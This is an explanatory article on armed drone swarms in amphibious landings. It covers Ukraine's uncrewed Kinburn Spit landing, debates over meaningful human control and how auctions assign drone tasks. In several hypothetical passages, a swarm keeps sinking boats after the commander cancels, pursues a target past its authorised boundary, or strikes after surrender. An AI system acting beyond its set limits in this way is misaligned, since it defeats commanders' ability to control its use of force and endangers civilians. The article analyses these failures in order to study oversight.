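# Human control and accountability for autonomous drone swarms in amphibious and littoral operations

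## What are drone swarms, and why use them in landings and coastal fighting?

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that share information and divide tasks, so that a person directs the group rather than each vehicle. The vehicles may fly, float, dive or drive, and one swarm can combine several kinds. Armed forces are developing swarms for many purposes, including scouting, clearing or attacking a defended coast before people land on it.

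An amphibious operation is a military operation launched from the sea to put forces ashore. It takes place in the littoral, the coastal zone where forces at sea and on land can affect each other. The seaward part of the littoral is the water a force must control to support troops ashore, and the landward part is the ground it can support and defend directly from the sea. Modern sensors and missiles reach hundreds of miles in both directions, so a fleet can come within range of weapons on land long before the shore is in sight.

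Landings are among the most dangerous operations an armed force can attempt, which is the main reason for wanting to send machines first. But a person directing a group of armed machines may not see, let alone approve, how each one uses its weapon.

### What makes a group of drones a swarm

A large group of drones is not necessarily a swarm. In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked Russian positions near Hlyboke, in the Kharkiv region, with surveillance and minelaying drones, one-way explosive robots in the air and on the ground, and armed ground robots. *Ukraine's Uncrewed Air and Ground Systems Teaming Marks a Watershed Moment* (Boyer, 2025) describes these machines as coordinated and remote-controlled. This doesn't require swarm software, because operators can coordinate by talking to each other while each steers a vehicle.

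A pre-programmed formation is not a swarm either. In a simple drone light show, each aircraft follows a path that a programmer set before take-off, and none changes its path in response to what another detects. A vehicle described as "autonomous" may also be following a preset path. C4ISRNET's *Marines' updated amphibious concept calls for disruptive technologies* includes a photograph of an uncrewed boat navigating "autonomously" at Camp Lejeune, North Carolina, on 12 July 2019, but the boat was following a predetermined course.

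A practical way to tell these arrangements apart is by what happens when one vehicle is lost. In a fixed formation, the gap stays open. Where people fly each drone, an operator notices the loss and asks a colleague to take over the job. In a swarm, the software reports the loss to the remaining vehicles and reassigns the task without a new order from anyone. Published accounts often leave out the detail needed to apply this test, and manufacturers have an obvious interest in using the word "swarm" loosely.

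Machine learning, in which engineers train a program on examples instead of writing out every rule, can do several jobs in a swarm. The most familiar is recognising objects, where a trained network takes a camera image and produces a label, such as "truck" or "boat", with a score for how well the image fits the label. Learned programs can also plan routes, such as by estimating which ground a wheeled vehicle can cross, and help divide tasks by predicting which drone would do a job best. But engineers often handle routes and tasks without learning, because a standard search for the shortest path may be enough, or a simple auction in which the drone closest to a task takes it.

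Ordinary code still handles most of the other tasks. It keeps an aircraft level, steers towards coordinates, sends messages, checks whether a vehicle is inside its permitted area and keeps the weapon's safety on until certain conditions are met. Ukraine's Rys ground vehicles use both kinds of software. According to TWZ's *Ukraine Lands Armed Robot Ashore In Russian-Held Territory Via Drone Boat*, they typically have a ballistic computer for accurate fire and artificial intelligence that helps detect, track and engage targets. The difference matters for control because an engineer can work out what a written rule will do by reading it, but finds a trained recogniser's errors mostly through testing.

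### Humans in, on and out of the loop

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Not every drone swarm is an autonomous weapon system. For example, a swarm might divide ammunition deliveries among its drones and never attack a target. A single missile can also be an autonomous weapon if it selects its own target.

Three terms describe where a person stands in relation to an attack:

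- **Human in the loop:** no attack happens until a person approves it.
- **Human on the loop:** the system attacks unless a supervising person stops it.
- **Human out of the loop:** the system selects and attacks targets, and no person approves the attack or supervises it with the means to stop it.

A weapon with a human on the loop is still an autonomous weapon system under the definition above, because the attack goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing.

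These terms describe a single function better than a whole machine. The US Department of the Navy's *Unmanned Campaign Framework* (2021) describes a scale from human operation through remote operation and human supervision to "near-independent autonomy", and adds that the level can be specific to a platform, system or subsystem. A boat might therefore navigate to a beach on its own while a person aims and fires its gun, so calling the boat autonomous doesn't specify who decides to shoot.

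### The phases of a landing

US Army doctrine distinguishes four types of amphibious operation, described in the manual chapter *Amphibious Operations*. An assault establishes forces on a hostile shore, a raid puts them there only temporarily, a withdrawal takes them off, and a demonstration is a show of force intended to deceive the enemy. Planning, embarkation, rehearsal and movement to the objective come before any fighting at the beach. The sequence for an assault follows, with the work a swarm could do in each phase.

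**Reconnaissance.** The attacker needs to know the depth of the water, the slope of the beach and the position of mines, obstacles and guns. In *The First Waves of Amphibious Assault Will Be Unmanned* (2026), Brian Kerg, a US Marine Corps planner writing in a personal capacity, notes that US Navy swimmers in underwater demolition teams did much of this work in the Pacific during the Second World War, at great risk. A swarm could search several beaches at once, compare readings from its air, surface and underwater vehicles, and send more vehicles where the readings disagree.

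**Mine and obstacle clearance.** The demolition teams also cleared mines and opened gaps in beach obstacles. Drones could divide a lane into strips and clear them in parallel, and if a mine destroyed one vehicle, another could take over its strip. A 2011 proposal in a U.S. Naval Institute publication called for an uncrewed first wave and uncrewed breaching vehicles. Plans at the time had crewed breaching vehicles landing about 30 minutes after the first amphibious tractors. Under the proposal, machines could cover this interval, and the Marine Corps would then no longer need an expensive vehicle able both to swim ashore and to fight inland. In *Marine Colonel Who Led Mideast Combat Deployment Wants His Own Drone Boats* (Altman, 2026), the colonel similarly says that something has gone wrong if the first thing through a breach is not a robot.

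**Suppressing a defence** means stopping its crews from using their weapons, by destroying the weapons, forcing the crews into cover or giving them too much to shoot at. A swarm could approach several gun positions from different directions at once. It could also draw fire, so that the defenders reveal where they are and use up ammunition. Unarmed drones could draw fire, but striking the guns requires lethal force, and confusing a gun position with a fishing shed would then lead to deaths.

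The first troops ashore have to seize a lodgement, a patch of ground large enough for others to land behind them. Armed ground robots could do some of this, but terrain limits them. RAND notes in *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) that most ground robots run on wheels or tracks, while infantry can climb, jump or wade past obstacles that still stop a robot.

**Build-up ashore.** A lodgement survives only if the attacker adds forces and supplies faster than the defender can react. *Definitions and terms*, US Navy training material reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, stresses the need for a swift, uninterrupted build-up of combat power. This phase has the best evidence from combat, although that evidence concerns individual robots rather than swarms. *Ukraine's new ground robot switches from land to water in seconds* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that an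 amphibious Ukrainian ground robot made its first supply run in September 2026, covering 40 kilometres over land and water. Altman (2026) published an interview with the commander of a unit that had designed or modified vehicles for such work in *Inside Ukraine's First Combat Deployment Of Robotic Amphibious Vehicles*.

Ground robots already carry supplies routinely in Ukraine. Euromaidan Press, in *Ukraine put armed robot on Russian-held ground. Naval drone was landing craft* (2026), counted 16,676 logistics and evacuation missions by ground robots in June 2026 alone. In Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, combat makes up only 2 percent of ground-robot tasks, according to War on the Rocks' *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*. These robots mostly work from established positions along known routes, but a landing force would have to bring its spare parts, repair teams and communications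 by sea.

### Precision weapons and the crewed first wave

Kerg argues for sending machines first because of the threat that long-range precision weapons pose to ships. A landing force crosses the water in a few large vessels, some carrying thousands of people. Satellites, aircraft and drones make those vessels hard to hide, and accurate missiles are now cheap enough for a defender to fire many of them. The attacking fleet has to stop every missile, because the loss of one ship may leave too few troops to finish the landing. That loss would also force a political leader to choose between a humiliating withdrawal and a much larger war.

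Chinese military writers describe a similar danger. According to People's Liberation Army textbooks cited by the Modern War Institute in *Systems over Steel*, including one from 2014, anti-ship missiles and long-range artillery prevent large transports from safely approaching a contested coast to unload armour. Cheap drones add to the danger closer to shore. Naval News, in *History in the Making*, expects drone boats and first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, to pick off slow landing ships and then attack marines on the beach before they can secure it.

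Kerg supports his argument by pointing to how rare opposed landings have become. By his count, the last one by at least a brigade against a seriously defended area was Sri Lanka's Operation Balavegaya in 1991, and the Tamil Tigers who held the area had few if any anti-ship weapons. In 2022 Russia massed landing ships for an assault on Odesa, but abandoned the plan after Ukraine sank the cruiser *Moskva* and hit other vessels. The Odesa case is stronger evidence than his other example, that China has attempted no assault on Taiwanese territory since 1955. For much of that time precision weapons were neither cheap nor plentiful, and China had other reasons to hold back.

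Uncrewed landing craft need no life support or passenger protection, so they are cheaper and quicker to build. An attacker can therefore send many small ones and force the defender to spread its fire. Losing them also kills nobody on the attacking side. Kerg compares Iran's shooting down of an uncrewed US Global Hawk in 2019, after which the United States called off its retaliation, with the loss of a crewed F-15E over Iran in April 2026, which led to massive strikes and a dangerous rescue. Two incidents in such different circumstances are weak evidence. If Kerg is right, however, a failed assault would do leaders less political harm, which would also make them readier to order one.

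### Why jamming pushes designers towards autonomy

A remotely operated vehicle depends on its link to the operator. War on the Rocks describes this problem on land, where many early Ukrainian ground robots had a control range of two to five kilometres, but supply and evacuation routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres or more. At a top speed of about 15 kilometres per hour, a robot can need hours of unbroken control for one mission. Units switch between radio, Starlink satellite terminals, fibre-optic cable and relay drones according to distance and terrain. When the video link fails, a vehicle may be stranded in a crater or on an open road. Since mid-2026 Russia has also deployed jammers that flood the satellite frequencies Starlink terminals use.

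A vehicle that loses its communications link can only stop, follow a fixed instruction such as returning to its starting point, or continue the task using its own sensors and software. Turning back abandons the mission, and a vehicle that stops in front of a defended beach is usually lost. The Department of the Navy therefore lists limited or unreliable communications among the conditions that make autonomy critical, along with unpredictable surroundings, overwhelming data and the need to adapt at machine speed.

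Jamming is a good reason to let drones navigate autonomously, but it does not settle whether they should attack autonomously. A designer can let a boat steer itself through jamming and still lock its weapon until a person is back in contact, though some targets will then escape or fire first. Jamming also interferes with the messages drones send each other, so a heavily jammed swarm may break up into separate machines working from incomplete or outdated information.

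### Experiments by the US Marine Corps and the Royal Marines

The US Marine Corps has worked on swarming landing craft for about a decade. In 2016 Lieutenant General Robert Walsh, who then led its combat development command, described a first wave of robots "sensing, locating and maybe killing out front of those Marines". Sandboxx traced the project that followed, the Unmanned Swarming Amphibious Assault Craft, in *The Marines want to make their secret beach-swarming drones autonomous*. By 2018 the Office of Naval Research had 13 Quadskis, small civilian quad bikes that convert to watercraft, as stand-ins for a future military design. Engineers had shown that the software could drive a Quadski on land and do basic manoeuvres on water, and had collected sensor data in surf two to three feet high.

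Those results concern mobility and do not show a swarm storming a beach. Public information became scarce after 2019, and the Office of Naval Research declined to answer Sandboxx's questions. The fiscal 2024 budget request included money to design autonomy for the craft, within a group of efforts worth about $8.6 million. Under a separate heading, it included plans to begin field-testing AI-enabled command and control. In July 2025 the heads of the Marine Corps and the Navy approved a new concept for amphibious operations, according to the U.S. Marine Corps announcement *Publication and Availability of a Concept for 21st Century Amphibious Operations*. Kerg notes that the services expect more uncrewed systems under the concept, but its time frame is 2040–2045.

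Britain's Royal Marines have shown something closer to a working swarm. In July 2021, during an exercise called Autonomous Advance Force 4.0, they operated six medium-to-heavy-lift drones as a single swarm under one ground control. The drones carried ammunition to assaulting troops and blood to medics, then switched to reconnaissance for practice raids. 19FortyFive's account, *The Royal Marines Have Swarm Drones That Can Attack Underwater*, describes supply, reconnaissance and target identification but, despite its title, reports no attack by the swarm.

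### Ukraine's uncrewed landing on the Kinburn Spit

Ukraine carried out the first known uncrewed landing in combat. On 13 July 2026 the 123rd Territorial Defence Brigade released a video from the Kinburn Spit, a sandy peninsula at the mouth of the Dnipro that Russian troops entered in 2022. Ukrainian commandos had crossed the water themselves to raid the spit in August 2024. This time an uncrewed boat ran onto the beach and lowered a ramp, a wheeled ground vehicle with a machine gun drove off it, and the boat left.

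The military effect is unclear. Naval News counted at least three rounds in the footage. Two hit the sand in front of the target, and the arc of the last suggested that the gun was firing at the limit of its range. The brigade gave no details of damage or casualties. It called the spit occupied territory, but Ukraine's Southern Defence Forces had announced on 25 June that Russian troops were withdrawing from their positions there, as York (2026) noted in *'A new era of war begins'*. TWZ could not establish whether any had returned and suggested that the mission might have been reconnaissance, a demonstration or both.

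Accounts of the landing's size also differ. David Axe (2026), in *Ukraine Just Organized The First All-Robot D-Day*, described several boats and several ground vehicles, dated the landing to 25 June and identified a .50-calibre gun. The brigade's own statement and Kerg both give one boat and one ground vehicle, while TWZ and Naval News identified a smaller 7.62 mm gun. The evidence favours the smaller version, and Axe's date may come from the withdrawal announcement made that day. Axe agrees that the landing was more an experiment than a serious operation.

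These accounts give no evidence of a swarm or an autonomous attack. One machine carried another to the beach while an aerial drone filmed, and no report describes the three dividing tasks among themselves. Kerg describes the machine gun as remote-controlled. War on the Rocks adds that it had an AI-assisted targeting system, but such a system can find and follow a target while an operator still decides whether to fire. Naval News called the raid "completely automated", but the published evidence supports this only in the sense that nobody was aboard.

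As of November 2026, no known public account documents the use of a machine-directed lethal swarm in an actual landing. Ukrainian forces have reportedly used aerial swarms in land combat, while the Chinese Atlas system and Taiwanese drone boats are publicly known only from demonstrations and tests. Secret programmes may have gone further.

### Kerg's forecast and the evidence since

Two weeks after the video appeared, Kerg predicted that uncrewed landings equivalent to a crewed brigade or larger could take place within one or two years. A brigade usually has several thousand soldiers, so this would be a very large increase from one boat and one gun. He bases his prediction on how quickly a country mobilised for war can adapt and replace its losses. War on the Rocks reports that the number of Ukrainian military units using ground robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and May 2026, which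 is consistent with rapid adaptation. But most of those robots carry supplies, and the increase is little evidence that hundreds of armed vehicles could cross open water together and fight on arrival.

Kerg cautions that nobody has shown that robots can hold and expand a lodgement after the first wave, or break out of it towards a port or an airfield. He thinks later waves will almost certainly need people, if only to maintain and repair the machines. He also accepts that a defender can meet a robot landing with its own drones, and that the outcome would then depend on how many drones each side had and how fast it could replace its losses.

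Kerg's essay seems to have drawn no direct published reply, but other work is relevant to it. RAND had argued in April 2026, before the landing, that ground robots would matter most in supporting roles for the foreseeable future. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* likewise finds that Ukraine still needs soldiers to clear trenches and hold ground. Neither view contradicts Kerg's narrower claim that machines should go first and people should follow. Operation Vivaldi, which Ukraine's Third Army Corps made public in September 2026, gives that claim some support. *Can Robots Bring Maneuver Warfare Back?* (RealClearDefense, 2026) describes heavy drones dropping explosive ground robots ten kilometres behind Russian lines, and cites the corps commander's claim that drones and ground robots went ahead of the infantry to open the way.

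The brigade-size forecast has fared less well so far. In November 2026, Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots against Russian lines without any soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them (Axe 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). Axe thought the setback would matter little because Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of such machines and a later attempt could succeed.

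## What does meaningful human control mean for a swarm?

Meaningful human control requires people to keep enough knowledge of, influence over and responsibility for each use of force. Few reject this general aim, but governments and scholars disagree about how much control is enough and what it should apply to. Swarms make the disagreement harder to settle because one order can set dozens of machines moving and lead to several attacks that nobody chose individually.

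### From a campaign group to the UN

Article 36, a British group that campaigns for tighter limits on weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. A year later, governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects, and the phrase spread through those talks. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) credits it with shifting the debate from definitions of the technology to the role people should play. Article 36's *Swarms* (2019) discusses drone swarms specifically, including the fear that armed mini-drones in almost unlimited numbers could amount to weapons of mass destruction.

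*The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) reports that Russia considered the phrase "meaningful human control" politicising and the United States considered it divisive. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes that the UN expert group has since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This wording combines "judgement", the term the United States prefers, with "control", the term it has resisted.

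The US preference for "judgment" over "control" dates from 2012, when the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its internal policy on autonomous weapons. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) explain in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* that US officials found "control" misleading and too restrictive, because it may imply that a weapon depends on constant human input. The US delegation to the UN talks gave the example of an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but exercises little judgement, because they press the button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike.

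A commander can also exercise judgement without control, by thinking hard about an order, launching the weapon and then losing contact with it. The directive does not rely on judgement alone. If a weapon cannot complete an attack in line with the operator's intentions, it should break off or seek further human input, which Firlej and Taeihagh regard as a classic form of direct control.

### A swarm in a marked bay

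A hypothetical case makes the rival accounts easier to compare. A landing force is approaching a coast, and its commander authorises a swarm to attack armed boats inside a marked bay for 30 minutes. This is a bounded authorisation, in which a human approves attacks in advance on stated kinds of target within a stated area and period. The commander does not select individual boats. Fishing boats may also be using the bay, and an armed boat may surrender, leave or take civilians aboard before the 30 minutes are over.

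### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. The conditions draw on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. Roughly, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it could have responded to good reasons for acting differently and they accept that process as their own.

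Tracking means that a system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Longo (2026) separates these requirements in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*. The system must represent the facts accurately enough for its task, and its behaviour must change when the responsible people change their purposes or instructions. A machine can track a reason without understanding it. If an engineer writes a rule that ends an attack when a boat raises a white flag, and the sensors can detect the flag, the machine responds to surrender.

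In the bay, the commander is attacking because armed boats threaten the landing force. The swarm fails to track the facts if its software mistakes a rack of fishing rods for a gun. It fails to track the commander's reason if the commander cancels the landing and the drones keep sinking boats. A person watching the attack on a screen solves neither problem unless that person can change what the drones do.

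Tracing means that the system's actions lead back to at least one person who helped design or use it and who has a proper moral and technical understanding of it. For the bay, the commander would need to know roughly what the software classifies as an armed boat, how often it is wrong, and what the drones do when they lose contact. In practice, different people hold this knowledge. An engineer knows the software's weaknesses, an intelligence officer knows which fishing boats use the bay, and the commander knows the plan.

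Longo allows the trace to end at an institution as well as at a person. This suits large organisations but weakens the condition, because an armed force can nearly always claim to understand its own weapons, even when the officer who gave the order did not. Tracking and tracing also describe what control should achieve, but not how a commander can achieve it. They do not directly settle whether 30 minutes is too long or the bay too large.

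### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

Boulanin and colleagues offer more practical guidance. Their study, which the Swedish-based peace research institute SIPRI produced together with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), starts from a feature of every autonomous weapon: the weapon applies force when its sensor data match a stored target profile, so the person who activates it does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. People can compensate for this lost knowledge with three kinds of measure:

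- Limits on the weapon restrict its targets, its tasks, the area and duration of its operation, and the effects of its attacks. They also include ways of switching it off.
- Limits on the environment keep civilians and the weapon apart. In the bay, patrol boats could turn fishing boats back at the entrance before the attack begins.
- Supervision lets a person watch the operation and intervene, for example by stopping the attack when a ferry appears.

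The commander's order places limits only on the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues think such limits may be enough where every target is military by nature, such as a warship or an incoming missile, and its status will not change during the operation. But an "armed boat" may be a fishing boat with a machine gun bolted to the deck. Such a boat is a military target because of how its crew uses it, and the crew can stop using it that way within half an hour. On this reasoning, the commander would also have to control who enters the bay and keep someone supervising. They find that supervision seems necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings, which do not include a bay during a landing.

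An advantage of this account is that an outside investigator can check whether the order had a time limit, whether anyone cleared the bay and whether the supervisor's stop command worked. It is weaker as a test of what the people involved understood. A unit could put every measure in place while its commander had little idea how the software recognised a boat, a failure that tracing would expose.

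### From control to command

Hepworth and colleagues think control is the wrong concept. They define meaningful human control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene in a system's actions, and they want to replace it with "meaningful human command". (Devitt used that phrase in 2023 for a different proposal, in which people write directives for the machine in advance.) They base their proposal on mission command, a practice in many Western armed forces in which a leader tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets limits and leaves them to work out how. In the Australian doctrine they cite, command includes responsibility, authority and accountability, while control is narrower and concerns carrying out orders.

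Under this proposal, the commander in the bay would first state the purpose, which is to stop armed boats from reaching the landing craft. The order would then set the boundary and time limit, and list events that require the swarm to report or ask for instructions, such as a boat turning back towards harbour. Within those limits the software could divide the work in any way, and one machine could pass parts of the mission to others. Designers would shape the constraints and preferences in the software, and commanders would train with the system to learn its limitations, but Hepworth and colleagues do not expect anyone to predict every action. They argue that a commander can have justified confidence in how a machine performs, though they accept that trust cannot be mutual because a machine does not trust anyone.

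Their own example, a fictional casualty evacuation, shows a difficulty. A commander tells an autonomous ground vehicle to send a recommendation if it leaves the planned route and adds more than 5 percent to its travel time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour afterwards because it served the purpose of saving the casualty.

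The same flexibility would be dangerous in a weapon. Suppose an armed boat flees past the edge of the bay while communications are down. Pursuing it would serve the commander's purpose but exceed the limit the commander set. An order to a weapon would therefore have to state which limits the software may never relax. Hepworth and colleagues call for legal and ethical guardrails, but a story about one vehicle carrying a wounded soldier gives little idea of how those would work in an armed swarm.

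### Each drone, each attack or the whole mission

All these accounts leave open what exactly a person should control. "The swarm" sounds like the obvious answer, but Verbruggen argues that nobody can command a swarm as such. The group is an abstraction, and only the individual machines physically exist. An operator can influence them in four ways:

- switch to another pre-programmed package of behaviours;
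- change a setting, such as the minimum distance between drones;
- steer one drone to which the others respond;
- place virtual markers that attract the drones or keep them away.

The group's behaviour then results from how the machines react to each other and their surroundings. Verbruggen therefore distinguishes between the swarm's autonomy relative to the person and each machine's autonomy relative to the swarm. Even when a person chooses the target, the machines may have some freedom in how they attack it.

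**Control over each drone** gives people the most detailed influence. In the bay, each drone would have its own operator, who would look at a boat before firing. But this gives up most of the benefit of a swarm and needs a reliable link to every drone, which Verbruggen considers unrealistic in most situations. Operators can also miss faults that appear only in the group, and verifying that each drone meets its specification doesn't prove that the drones will behave as intended together. Six drones might each correctly identify the same armed boat and all strike it, doing far more damage to the fishing boats beside it than any one operator expected.

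**Control over each attack** keeps human judgement close to the moment of harm, so a person can examine a particular boat and the people near it. Boulanin and colleagues stress that people may show mercy even when the law would let them shoot, whereas a weapon that fires when sensor data match a target profile removes this discretion unless a supervisor has the time and means to intervene.

This kind of control does not cover the choices software makes before the decision, such as which part of the bay to search first, which boats to show the operator and from what angle. Timing is also a problem, because a swarm needs time to coordinate after each command. Verbruggen describes research on "neglect benevolence", the idea that an operator may get a better result by waiting than by sending another instruction. For example, repeated orders to regroup can scatter a half-formed swarm further.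 An operator who reacts to every new sighting in the bay might therefore end up with less control.

**Control over the whole mission** means that the commander decides once, before launch. This still works under jamming and makes full use of the swarm, but the commander gives up knowledge of individual attacks. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) calls this prior control and contrasts it with real-time control. An early decision leaves more time for moral deliberation but relies on less accurate information. By the 25th minute, the commander's picture of the bay may be badly out of date. Verbruggen points out that pre-programmed tactics reflect their designers' intentions, so the commander may also have less influence on the plan than it seems.

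The choice between these levels depends partly on what counts as one attack. Boulanin and colleagues hold that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because from then on it endangers anything in the area that fits its target profile. On this view, the whole half-hour in the bay could be a single attack. Others hold that an attack begins whenever the weapon detects or selects a target, so the same order could produce ten attacks. A government that promises human control over every attack could therefore need a person to make either one decision or ten during that half-hour, depending on the definition it uses.

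No single level of control preserves everything that matters, so a sensible arrangement would combine them. The commander would set the mission's purpose and limits, a person would judge individual attacks where time and communications allow, and a fixed rule in each drone would lock its weapon outside the bay. How well this would work is uncertain. When Verbruggen wrote, engineers had tested most swarms only in simulations or laboratories, and UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, described human involvement in swarms as a new area of research. Later systems may be easier to direct, but Verbruggen found the behaviour of designs without a central planner, which cope best with jamming, harder to predict.

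### Conditions for effective supervision

Longo argues that having a human in the loop is not enough for effective oversight. Drawing on earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, Longo writes that the supervisor must also have the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, self-control and fitting intentions. Longo's report concerns civil crisis management, such as searching for disaster survivors, so it offers a general argument about supervision but no evidence about armed attacks. However, the project behind it develops swarms for both military and first-responder operations.

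The conditions apply to the bay with little change. A supervisor whose stop command takes two minutes to reach the drones lacks power over an attack that takes one minute. Someone who sees only a red symbol marked "armed boat" lacks the information to question it. Someone at the end of a 14-hour shift may no longer have the self-control to resist approving whatever appears. A supervisor whose only aim is to clear the bay quickly, whoever is in it, lacks fitting intentions.

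Longo argues that people and institutions should control the mission's purpose, its boundaries and the classifications that carry moral weight, and should be able to intervene where feasible. Longo does not require a person to direct every drone movement, so the software can handle navigation, mapping and search. In the bay, the label "armed boat" carries more moral weight than any other software output, so people should focus on it first.

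### Is the phrase too vague to apply?

Critics object that a standard with so many meanings cannot guide anyone. Verbruggen found scholars using "meaningful human control" to mean a person's place in or on the loop, the stages at which people can interfere, a legal device to keep people responsible, and a design principle. Eklund, in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, adds that terms such as "predictability" and "understanding" have no definitive meaning, so people must interpret them for each application. The main participants in the debate also disagree about whether an operator must always be able to cancel an operation. Two officers could therefore disagree about whether the order for the bay meets the standard.

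People can agree on control measures even when they disagree about the theory behind them. At the workshop that informed the SIPRI and ICRC study, some experts thought better technology would eventually reduce the need for human control, while others thought the law required human judgement whatever the technology. Boulanin and colleagues report that both groups accepted, as a minimum, limits on the weapon, limits on its environment and human supervision. Hepworth and colleagues, who want to replace the concept of meaningful human control, list four elements that existing definitions share: operators with adequate training and information, a real chance to intervene, a well-tested and predictable system, and clear accountability.

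Some vagueness may also be unavoidable. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that small changes in context can greatly change a moral assessment, and argue that no simple checklist can capture how to design meaningful control. Thirty minutes might be acceptable in an empty bay and reckless in one with a ferry service. The law of armed conflict already relies on open terms, such as its ban on "excessive" civilian harm. Commanders applying that ban can draw on training and established practice, but nothing comparable exists yet for swarms. The objection is therefore strong against using the phrase alone as a legal rule, but much weaker against a standard that specifies the measures for a particular type of weapon and setting.

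### Does control defeat the purpose of autonomy?

Hepworth and colleagues find it paradoxical to field autonomous systems and then restrict them enough for a person to control them. Armed forces want autonomy because links fail, events move too fast and there are too many machines for the operators. Constant supervision brings all three problems back. It also makes the link an obvious target, since jamming it would stop the attack. If the swarm in the bay had to wait for approval while armed boats closed on the landing craft, people aboard could die because of that safeguard.

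This objection counts strongly against constant supervision, but meaningful human control does not have to mean constant supervision. Van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO distinguish between making a moral decision and carrying it out. A guided torpedo, for example, steers itself towards a target that people chose before launch. On this view, a swarm can act at machine speed on a decision people have already made, and a supervisor can make late adjustments whenever the link works.

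The comparison with a torpedo has limits. Verbruggen warns against judging swarms by the standards for munitions, because a swarm can do far more after launch and its parts respond to one another, so people need some control after launch as well. The TNO researchers themselves place machines on a spectrum, according to how much freedom each has to interpret its order. A mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's acoustic signature and an uncrewed vessel that attacks any contact it classifies as a threat both have more freedom than a torpedo.

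The wording of the order therefore matters as much as the length of the attack. If the commander names a known class of naval attack craft, the software has little to interpret. An order to attack "armed boats" leaves the software to determine whether a fishing boat with a rifle aboard counts as armed, a question the commander may never have considered.

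## How do human orders become a swarm's actions?

When a commander orders a swarm to attack armed boats in a bay, software works out each drone's route, camera angles and, in an armed swarm, weapon releases. It fills in details at every stage, and the commander may not have intended some of them.

### From an order to a moving drone

Suppose the commander of the landing force wants to know which boats in the bay carry weapons before authorising any attack. The order then passes through five steps:

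1. **A person states a goal and limits.** The commander asks for a close look at every boat within 30 minutes and forbids the drones to leave the bay.
2. **Software splits the goal into tasks.** It divides the bay into search sectors and creates an inspection task for each contact, meaning an object that a sensor has detected but nobody has identified.
3. **The drones divide the tasks among themselves.** Engineers call this step task allocation.
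4. **Each drone plans and acts.** It works out a route, avoids obstacles and points its camera.
5. **Reports return.** The drones send back positions, images and battery levels, and software combines them into one picture of the bay.

Steps 2 to 5 then repeat without a new order. A new contact creates a new task, and the loss of a drone leads to a new allocation. Twenty minutes into the search, the drones may be working mainly on tasks that did not exist when the commander gave the order. The commander's limits apply to these new tasks only if the software attaches them to each one.

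### Central plans, local rules and auctions

With central planning, one computer collects the position, battery level and equipment of every drone and calculates a plan for the whole group. There are more than 3.6 million ways to assign ten drones to ten tasks, one each, and a good algorithm can find the best one without checking them all. A person can also inspect the whole plan in one place. If the radio link to a drone fails, the planner can no longer send that drone new instructions or check whether it is still working. If the planning computer fails, the drones get no new plan unless another machine can take over.

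Under local rules, each drone reacts to what it senses nearby, for example by keeping its distance from other drones and heading for unsearched water. No computer plans for the group. Losing the link to the commander barely disturbs such a swarm, and some designs need no radio between drones because each one can watch its neighbours. But the group may split up, and a commander without a link cannot recall it. There may also be no list of which drone is doing what.

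An auction falls between these designs. Software announces a task, each drone replies with a bid estimating the resources it would need, and the drone with the lowest bid gets the task. The drones do most of the calculation themselves and exchange only short messages, but the auction depends on those messages arriving.

### An auction for two contacts

In this example, three drones bid for the inspection of contacts A and B. Each bid is the drone's travel time in minutes.

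| | Contact A | Contact B |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Drone 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Drone 3 | 6 | 6 |

Each drone can take only one task, and the lowest bid is assigned first. Drone 1 therefore goes to A with a bid of 2. Of the remaining bids for B, drone 2's bid of 4 is lower than drone 3's bid of 6, so drone 2 goes to B and drone 3 stays in reserve. The total travel time is six minutes, and no other pairing has a lower total.

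This rule doesn't always find the shortest total time. If drone 1 needed only three minutes to reach B and drone 2 needed nine, the auction would still send drone 1 to A. Drone 3 would then take B, for a total of eight minutes. Sending drone 1 to B and drone 2 to A would take only six.

Suppose the swarm loses drone 1 just after the original auction. Task A is auctioned again, and drone 3 takes it as the only bidder because drone 2 already has a task. Auctioning both tasks again would have sent drone 2 to A and drone 3 to B, for a total of nine minutes instead of ten. A designer may still prefer to keep drone 2 on task B, because constant reassignment wastes time and makes the swarm harder for a person to follow.

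If drone 1 goes silent, it may have crashed, or the enemy may only be jamming its radio. If it is still flying, both it and drone 3 will arrive at A. Jamming can also split the swarm into two groups, each of which holds its own auction and sends a drone to the same contact. During an inspection, this only wastes one drone's time, but in an attack the second drone might strike after the crew has surrendered or a rescue boat has arrived.

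### When the reason for approval disappears

Suppose it is dusk, and a person approved the task at contact A because drone 1 had an infrared camera that could show whether people were on deck. The auction has reassigned the task to drone 3, which has no infrared camera, so the reason for the approval no longer holds. Because the drones bid only on travel time, the auction did not account for the missing camera. The swarm no longer meets the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons.

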